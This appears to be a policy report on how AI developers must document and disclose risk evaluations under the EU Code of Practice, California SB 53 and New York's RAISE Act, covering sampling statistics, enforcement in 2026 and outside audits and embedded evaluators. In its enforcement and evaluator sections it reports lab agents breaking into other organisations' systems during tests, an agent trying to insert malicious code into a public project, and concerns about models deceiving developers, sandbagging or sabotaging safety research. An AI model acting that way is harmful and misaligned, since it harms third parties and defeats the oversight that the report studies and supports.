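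The Code covers two documents with similar names. Providers of most general-purpose models keep Model Documentation and share parts of it with the AI Office on request and parts with companies that build on the model. The Model Report applies only to models with systemic risk, and the developer must give it to the AI Office without being asked.

### What the Model Report contains

A developer first describes the model, its versions and how it should behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). It must then justify going ahead by explaining in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, stating its safety margins, and listing the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also explains how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. These reasons serve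 much of the purpose of a safety case, although the Code prescribes no particular form of argument.

The invented company would find this section hard to write because the threshold lies within the margin of error of its model's score, which leaves no real safety margin to report. It would also have to list a prompt or tool that lifts the score above 65 as one of the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

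Signatories then provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so they can't report only the tests that went well, although they make the first judgement about which results are relevant. They describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare the scores with any human baselines, across model versions and across test settings. A developer whose model scored very differently with two harnesses, as GPT-6 Astra did, would therefore have to report both results if the test bore on a systemic risk.

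The developer also compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. It describes the limits of its safeguards and outlines how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

The Code also addresses two gaps that Reed and colleagues found in all three model reports they examined in 2025. It requires developers to give the AI Office samples from each relevant evaluation and the conditions under which the justification fails, but developers can still omit both from public reports.

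The full report must reach the AI Office by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. The developer may redact only what national security laws require. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version contains the reasons for accepting the risk and any material changes to the risk landscape, but not the test results, so the AI Office may not receive those until three weeks after the model goes on the market.

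### Updates, retention and the public summary

A developer must revise its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a serious incident, near miss, new tool, better testing method or other development has materially undermined the report's justification. Before releasing a deliberate change to the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's abilities, tendencies and uses of tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace the model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The developer must give the AI Office each update, including a log of what changed and why, within five business days of approving it internally.

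The developer also keeps a detailed description of its evaluations, including their strategies and results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. This gives investigators time to revisit a test after the model has gone out of use. However, the wording doesn't clearly cover every answer the model gave, so a developer could keep a thorough description and still discard the item-level results.

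The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary contains high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and signatories may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

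### What five samples can show

The developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. For an AI agent, a sample can be a trajectory, which is the full record of its steps in one run.

If two per cent of outputs contain failures, the AI Office has about a ten per cent chance (1 − 0.98^5) of seeing at least one failure in five random samples. It would need 149 samples for a 95 per cent chance.

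| Share of outputs that are failures | Chance that five samples show one | Samples needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 2% | 10% | 149 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

The last column assumes a large pool of outputs. A smaller pool needs fewer samples, because each clean output drawn leaves fewer clean ones behind. If the invented company had only 200 outputs and four were failures, it would still need 105 samples, more than half of the test. Five clean samples are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

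Five samples are more useful for finding major faults. On the cybersecurity test where the official software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, any five samples would almost certainly have exposed the problem. Samples also show what kind of question a score is based on, which was unclear from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.

The Code partly compensates for the small random sample by also requiring developers to provide any trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a systemic risk, whether or not it was drawn. This matters for rare and serious events, which a small sample will probably miss. Five runs drawn at random from AISI's 122 would have had about a four per cent chance of including the one in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public project. The extra rule helps only if the developer has noticed the event.

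The AI Office can also ask for more samples. Signatories must then provide a "sufficiently large number" of random samples, but the Code does not say how many that is. The office could set the number by specifying the failure rate it wants to detect and the confidence it needs. Detecting a failure rate of two per cent with 95 per cent confidence, for example, would take 149 samples. But the request comes after the Model Report, when the model may already be on sale, and five samples without a failure give officials no particular reason to ask for more. They would do better to request larger samples routinely for the few evaluations on which a safety claim depends.

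### California's public summaries

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, instead requires large developers of frontier models to publish a frontier framework and comply with it. Smaller frontier developers are also covered but have lighter duties. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), which reproduces the main section of the law, lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models.

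Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework. Developers can include all this in a system card.

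The section does not specify how detailed a summary has to be. The invented company might write: "We tested the model's ability to find faults in laboratory procedures. It scored below our threshold. No outside evaluators took part." This summary might well satisfy the requirement, because it includes an assessment, a result and the extent of outside involvement. But it omits the score, the ten refusals, the margin of error and the threshold.

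The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements could fill some of this gap. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and its management and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

"It scored below our threshold" is literally true of the invented model, but its score exceeds the threshold if the company leaves out the refusals. If staff had never thought about how to count refusals, the company could argue that it followed a common practice. If staff had calculated the score without refusals and omitted it because it was inconvenient, the company would find it much harder to claim good faith. A court would need internal records to tell these situations apart, and a good summary wouldn't contain them.

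Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction, justify it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A company must therefore tell readers when it has redacted a weapons result, but not when it has left the same result out of a summary because it considers it unimportant.

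### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed one version of its law and then replaced the text. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it follows California's law in some key definitions but differs elsewhere.

The current text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with weapons, and cyberattacks carried out without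 meaningful human oversight. A developer could therefore leave many ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice to one person, out of its risk summaries.

New York's transparency report contains the same items as California's. The ban on misleading statements, the good-faith exception and the rules on redactions are also nearly identical in wording. One small difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California's section doesn't include those words.

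The laws differ more in the institutions they set up than in the documents they require. New York's law creates an office within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the office. The office can also make rules, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could therefore ask for scoring rules or sample outputs later, although the statute does not require it to.

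### Models that only the developer uses

A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or may never sell it. Its staff may give such a model fewer safeguards and more access to internal systems than they would give a model sold to customers. Rules triggered by a public release can fail to cover this internal use.

The European Model Report partly covers internal use. In it, the developer describes how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it decided to proceed with that use. But the report is due by the time the model reaches the market. A model that never reaches the market has no equivalent deadline, even though the wider Code requires developers to manage risks throughout a model's life.

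California and New York instead require large developers to report to the state regularly. In California, a developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies in writing. In New York, the new office must agree to any other schedule. The office must also provide a confidential way to submit the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

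National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department currently wants these summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If a developer finishes an assessment on 2 January, the state may not learn of it until 30 April. That delay is too long to warn anyone about a model the company is already using internally, though it may be acceptable for a periodic record.

Both states require a summary of "any assessment", which leaves open how many assessments a company must make. The framework requirement partly closes this gap, because developers must describe and follow a process for assessing and managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But a company whose framework promises a vague annual review would still have little to report in most quarters.

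### One test under three regimes

The table shows what the invented company would have to disclose if it had signed the EU Code, counted as a large frontier developer in both states, and used its 200 questions to assess a risk that all three regimes cover.

| Information | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | AI Office, by market entry or up to 15 business days later | Public, as a summary, by release | Public, as a summary, by release |
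| How graders counted the ten refusals | AI Office, with the result | Nobody, unless the summary would mislead without it | Nobody, unless the summary would mislead without it |
| Prompts, tools and time limits | AI Office, with the result | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sample answers | AI Office: five at random, more if it asks | Not specified | Not specified |
| Why the risk is acceptable, and when that would change | AI Office, by market entry | Public sees the general thresholds in the framework | Public sees the general thresholds in the framework, described in detail |
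| What the public can read | A high-level summary, if necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk | The summary, with redactions explained | The summary, with redactions explained |
| The same test on a model in internal use only | No fixed date for a Model Report | Emergency services office, every three months or on the developer's schedule | State office, within 30 days of each quarter or on an agreed schedule |
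| Retention | Evaluation descriptions and results, ten years | Redacted information, five years | Redacted information, five years |

None of the three requires the company to publish the marks for its 200 questions. The AI Office could obtain many of them by asking for a large sample, but a researcher outside government could not.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. According to the group, the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its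 abilities, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said in the model's system card that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company judged from indirect tests and expert opinion that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the framework ambiguous.

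OpenAI thus applied different default rules to the same model. It assumed the model had a dangerous cyber ability because it couldn't rule that out, but accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked autonomy. The second decision may have been right, but the framework would have settled the matter better by stating before the release which test results would count as evidence of autonomy.

This kind of ambiguity matters under the law. A company that reads its own framework too generously may have a good-faith defence if it is accused of misleading the public, but as the section is worded, that defence covers only statements, not a failure to comply with the framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state laws and would not confirm or deny an investigation.

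### Whether summaries are enough

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 requires little of companies. As he describes it, a company has to adopt a safety plan of its own choosing, follow it, and be honest about it. New York's legislators found that some developers' voluntary disclosures were not consistent and sufficient, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". But their law doesn't set a standard format for the summaries it requires, so two companies could describe the same test in ways that nobody could compare.

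The argument for summaries is that the full record, like the test items themselves, can help attackers and competitors. Under the European rules, the details therefore go to officials who are legally bound to keep them confidential. That works only if the officials have the time and expertise to read the details, and outsiders can't tell whether they do.

Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's documents against each other. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI because both the framework and the system card were public. If OpenAI had disclosed its reading of the framework only in a confidential report, the group would have had nothing to compare the framework with. Even a short public summary can therefore reveal a contradiction that would stay hidden in a long confidential report, provided the summary is specific enough to check.

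Much of what a state summary may omit could be published safely. The invented company could disclose its counting rule, its margin of error and the reason for its threshold without helping anyone make a weapon. A signatory already has to write these down for the AI Office. The need for secrecy justifies withholding the questions and some of the answers, but not the score.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after a summer of security incidents that had not triggered the law.

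### What compliance costs

A company that already tests its models can produce most of the documents with little extra work. Both state laws accept a system card in place of a separate report. Under the Code, a developer can refer to earlier reports and can cover several models in one Model Report if the models cannot be understood separately. Small and medium-sized companies can also provide less detail. Extracting five samples per evaluation from a complete record takes minutes.

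Larger samples mainly take more of the reader's time. If an official needs ten minutes for each output, five take less than an hour and 149 take about 25 hours. A trajectory from an agent that has worked for hours could take far longer than ten minutes to read. More of the burden would fall on the developer if the samples were hazardous, since its staff would have to check them and send them securely.

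Delay burdens developers more than paperwork does. A developer that changes its model every few weeks may have to complete a new risk assessment before each material change reaches European customers, which discourages frequent small improvements, including some that would make the model safer. The duty applies only when the developer has reason to think a change has materially undermined its earlier justification, so correcting a translation error would not trigger it.

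Differences between jurisdictions add to developers' work. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York allows 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days, and that an Illinois law starting in 2027 adds independent audits. The Code sets its own deadlines, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A company can meet every deadline by working to the shortest, but it needs lawyers to check whether one event falls under different definitions.

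These costs fall mainly on companies that can afford them. New York's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, so smaller frontier developers need only publish the basic transparency report and report critical incidents. A small company can therefore release a very capable model without summarising its risk assessments.

### Penalties and enforcement up to December 2026

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to O'Melveny, a law firm. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's fines apply to missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the New York law. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. For a company with sales of $10 billion,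 that is $300 million, or 300 times New York's maximum for a first violation. The state fines are small enough that a large company might treat one as a business expense, and it is likely to worry more about an investigation or a court order.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first, sent to recipients the Commission did not name, covered model security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A provider must answer such a request and risks a fine if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office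 can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

In October the inquiry turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported this. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told journalists the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

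If that reading prevails, a developer's duties could begin when its containment fails. The developer would then need records of tests it had considered outside the law, so keeping those records from the start would be prudent.

Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The same day, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging European leaders to back full enforcement. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

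California also acted on the incidents, though apparently not through SB 53's reporting rules. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement provisions, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. New York's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. A hack that injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage seems to count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, and that deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU Code, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

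At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

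California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both legal grounds are older and more general than SB 53, but documentation still matters to the case. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Attorney General Bonta as saying the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the breach.

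OpenAI has yet to answer the complaint's allegations in court. If the case proceeds, the state may obtain internal test records that a transparency report would not include. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit the day after the suit was filed, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect.

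## How outsiders can check a developer's report

California is seeking OpenAI's internal records through a subpoena and a lawsuit. Most outsiders have no such power. Depending on what the developer lets them see, they can check its report for consistency, rescore the stored outputs, rerun the test or audit the organisation.

| Check | Access needed | Errors it can find | Errors it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
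| Reading for consistency | The developer's published documents | Contradictions, gaps, conclusions that don't follow | False figures, and anything missing from every document |
| Rescoring stored outputs | Questions, answers, answer key and scoring rule | Wrong marks, a mistaken key, refusals counted in a convenient way | Weak prompting, altered answers, a model other than the one on sale |
| Rerunning the test | The same model version, questions and harness | Scores that don't repeat, abilities that better prompting brings out | Faults that affect both runs alike, and tests the developer never reported |
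| Auditing the organisation | Logs, internal documents, other models and staff | Unreported tests, ignored warnings, rules that staff didn't follow | Skilled deception by the people who control the records |

The Midas Project needed only published documents to compare OpenAI's framework with its system card. Similarly, a reader of the invented company's full table could object that the threshold lies within the margin of error, but would have to trust the company's count of 124 correct answers.

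Two outside biologists with the file of answers could mark all 200 again without seeing the original marks. They might find a mistake in the answer key, and they would certainly find the ten refusals. They would need the model itself to learn whether a better prompt would have produced better answers. The published figure is probably genuine if their rerun gives 62 per cent again, but the safety claim fails if a few days' work on the prompt raises the score to 68.

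None of this would reveal that the company had written several tests and published only the most reassuring result. Suppose the model's true average on such questions is 70 per cent. It would score below 65 on a set of 200 about one time in 20. If the company wrote five sets and reported only the lowest score, it would have a nearly one in four chance of reporting a score below 65. A rerun of the published set might well produce the same low score, because the score was low by chance in the choice of questions.

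To find the other four sets, someone has to look inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors sample logs at random, compare public documents with private ones, protect staff who report problems, and track how the company uses its computing power. Tracking computing power works better for large training runs than for small tests, since 200 questions use very little. Logs and conversations with staff are more promising for small tests. A company could also register each test with an outside body before running it, much as STREAM rewards developers for registering in advance what would change their conclusions.

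### Three levels of access for evaluators

How much an evaluator can learn from a rerun depends on what the developer provides. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer explains | When it might be enough |
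|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or with safeguards off | The system prompt, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each word and some internal activity, and retrain the model on chosen data | Test methods, sample sizes, margins of error, how well the filters perform | A release with a large jump in ability |
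| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings in full | Complete internal test reports and records of attacks on the safeguards | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluator's result |

Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, while one with grey-box access could read the probability directly. Retraining the model also helps show what it could do for someone who removed its refusals, which gives a more reliable upper limit on its ability.

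Deeper access carries risks for the developer. The probabilities a model assigns to words can help an outsider work out its size and design, and records of successful attacks would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging what they do. Some of the more ambitious technical protections are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use at scale.

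The three levels are meant to clarify what the EU Code of Practice means by appropriate access, which it asks for but doesn't define closely. Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as matching the Code's "best practice", AL2 its "state of the art" and AL3 its "more innovative" methods, though they expect that the standards may change.

### What an auditor can conclude at each assurance level

An evaluator can have excellent access to one model and still know little about the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an auditor's conclusions.

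| Level | Time | What the auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Testing through an ordinary connection found no evidence of a certain dangerous ability | The ability may need more skilled prompting, and the company's statements may be false |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud |
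| AAL-3, high | Several years | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company is complying even if it is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor of the invented company could state that three weeks of testing found no sign of useful help with weapons, but not that the company's report included every test. Brundage and colleagues don't expect auditors to catch a company selecting favourable results until AAL-2, and then only in the areas the auditors examine.

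They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor's finding is true of the part examined but not of the company as a whole. The invented company may sell a well-filtered model while its staff use an unfiltered one, or it may loosen a filter the week after the audit. An auditor at AAL-2 checks that the model being examined is the one customers get, which guards against some of these errors.

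Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million a year. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also have an interest in demand for it.

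### The Code's conditions for external evaluators

The EU *Code of Practice* requires signatories, by default, to have independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see.

The developer must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most risks and methods. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which helps keep private tests out of later training data.

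A developer can skip external testing in two cases. The first is when the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The second is when the developer searched early for external evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

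The exception for similar models depends heavily on the developer, because the comparison partly uses the developer's own scores on quick benchmarks. The successor that still scored 62 per cent but did much better on the critical step could appear to qualify. The Code rules out the exception if the developer knows of a difference that materially increases the risk, but a company that looked only at the averages wouldn't know about the improvement on that step.

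### METR's review of a staff survey at Anthropic

In 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its software and tools.

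METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists what the reviewers saw. Anthropic gave them the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. METR also drew on material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions, but did not repeat the survey.

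METR's main objection was to the answer choices. The lowest was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would all have chosen it, and the survey would have looked unanimous. METR recommended adding an option such as "below one per cent". It also doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, and pointed out that a model could speed up research dangerously before it replaced anyone.

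Five of the 16 had first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR noted that Anthropic had contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could bias the result. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

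The correspondence also revealed a mistake that readers of the public report could not have found. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) says in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. This is much the same problem as the invented company's ten refusals. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50 per cent and one missing.

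METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Its agreement depended on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. A reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed its criticism of the evidence, which was the more useful part of the review.

METR then updated its review, dropping its complaint about the missing answer and a smaller one about wording because it expected Anthropic to correct both. It kept its criticisms of the survey's design. The work ran from 6 March to 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

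### Audit laws and the White House Accord

Anthropic chose to have that section reviewed. It also lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request an external review of its Risk Reports, but the trust had not done so for the August edition, according to thezvi. Legislators have begun to make such reviews mandatory.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly audits for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions and responds to incidents. They want new releases and serious incidents to trigger their own reviews, and software to monitor the fastest changes continuously. An annual audit could establish whether a company follows its testing procedure, but the company might release and replace several models between audits.

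California's legislature has passed two bills on who may carry out outside checks. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations that are qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, transparency and accountability. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support for both in September, when they were on their way to the governor. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he wrote that OpenAI would rather have Congress require assessments under national standards, and that it had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported.

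The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). The companies can choose their auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees.

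### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to bring evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while only the developer is using the model, many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo adds that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

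The companies had announced these arrangements by the end of November:

| Company | Evaluator | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | The first evaluator it named |
| Anthropic | METR | Employee-like access from October, with published risk assessments |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Working as an evaluator |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, and two published reports |
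| OpenAI | METR | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and a planned test of its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. METR had begun studying the pace of Anthropic's research before the pledge, and the result shows that an outsider with internal data can reach a less reassuring conclusion than the developer did.

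OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, presents its programme as a pilot. Apollo Research's part follows a design from its own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Readers will be able to see which of these claims held up, and a general verdict on OpenAI's safety would not show them that.

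The pilot nevertheless falls short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions listed in the article come largely from the announcements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but also concludes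 that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Asking helps only if employees feel free to answer. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would hamper an organisational audit whatever the reason for the dismissals, because these audits depend heavily on staff who are willing to talk.

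### Confidential and hazardous evidence

Details of training can show both how risky a model is and how a competitor could build one. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence.

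Both companies disputed or qualified this account. Anthropic said that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it only redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over the full text. When METR reviewed the staff survey, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

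A developer can explain each redaction and have an outsider judge it. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the full and public versions. It considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound and outweighed the public's interest, and whether the material mattered to the conclusion. In an earlier review, METR (2025) found the redactions in Anthropic's pilot report justified on balance.

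The reviewer can then sign an attestation, confirming that it has seen the withheld evidence and saying what that evidence supports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, includes such a statement. METR writes that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. This is more useful than a general assurance of good cooperation because readers know what METR is vouching for.

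Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lets OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI calls its confirmation an attestation too, but a company's statement about itself is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

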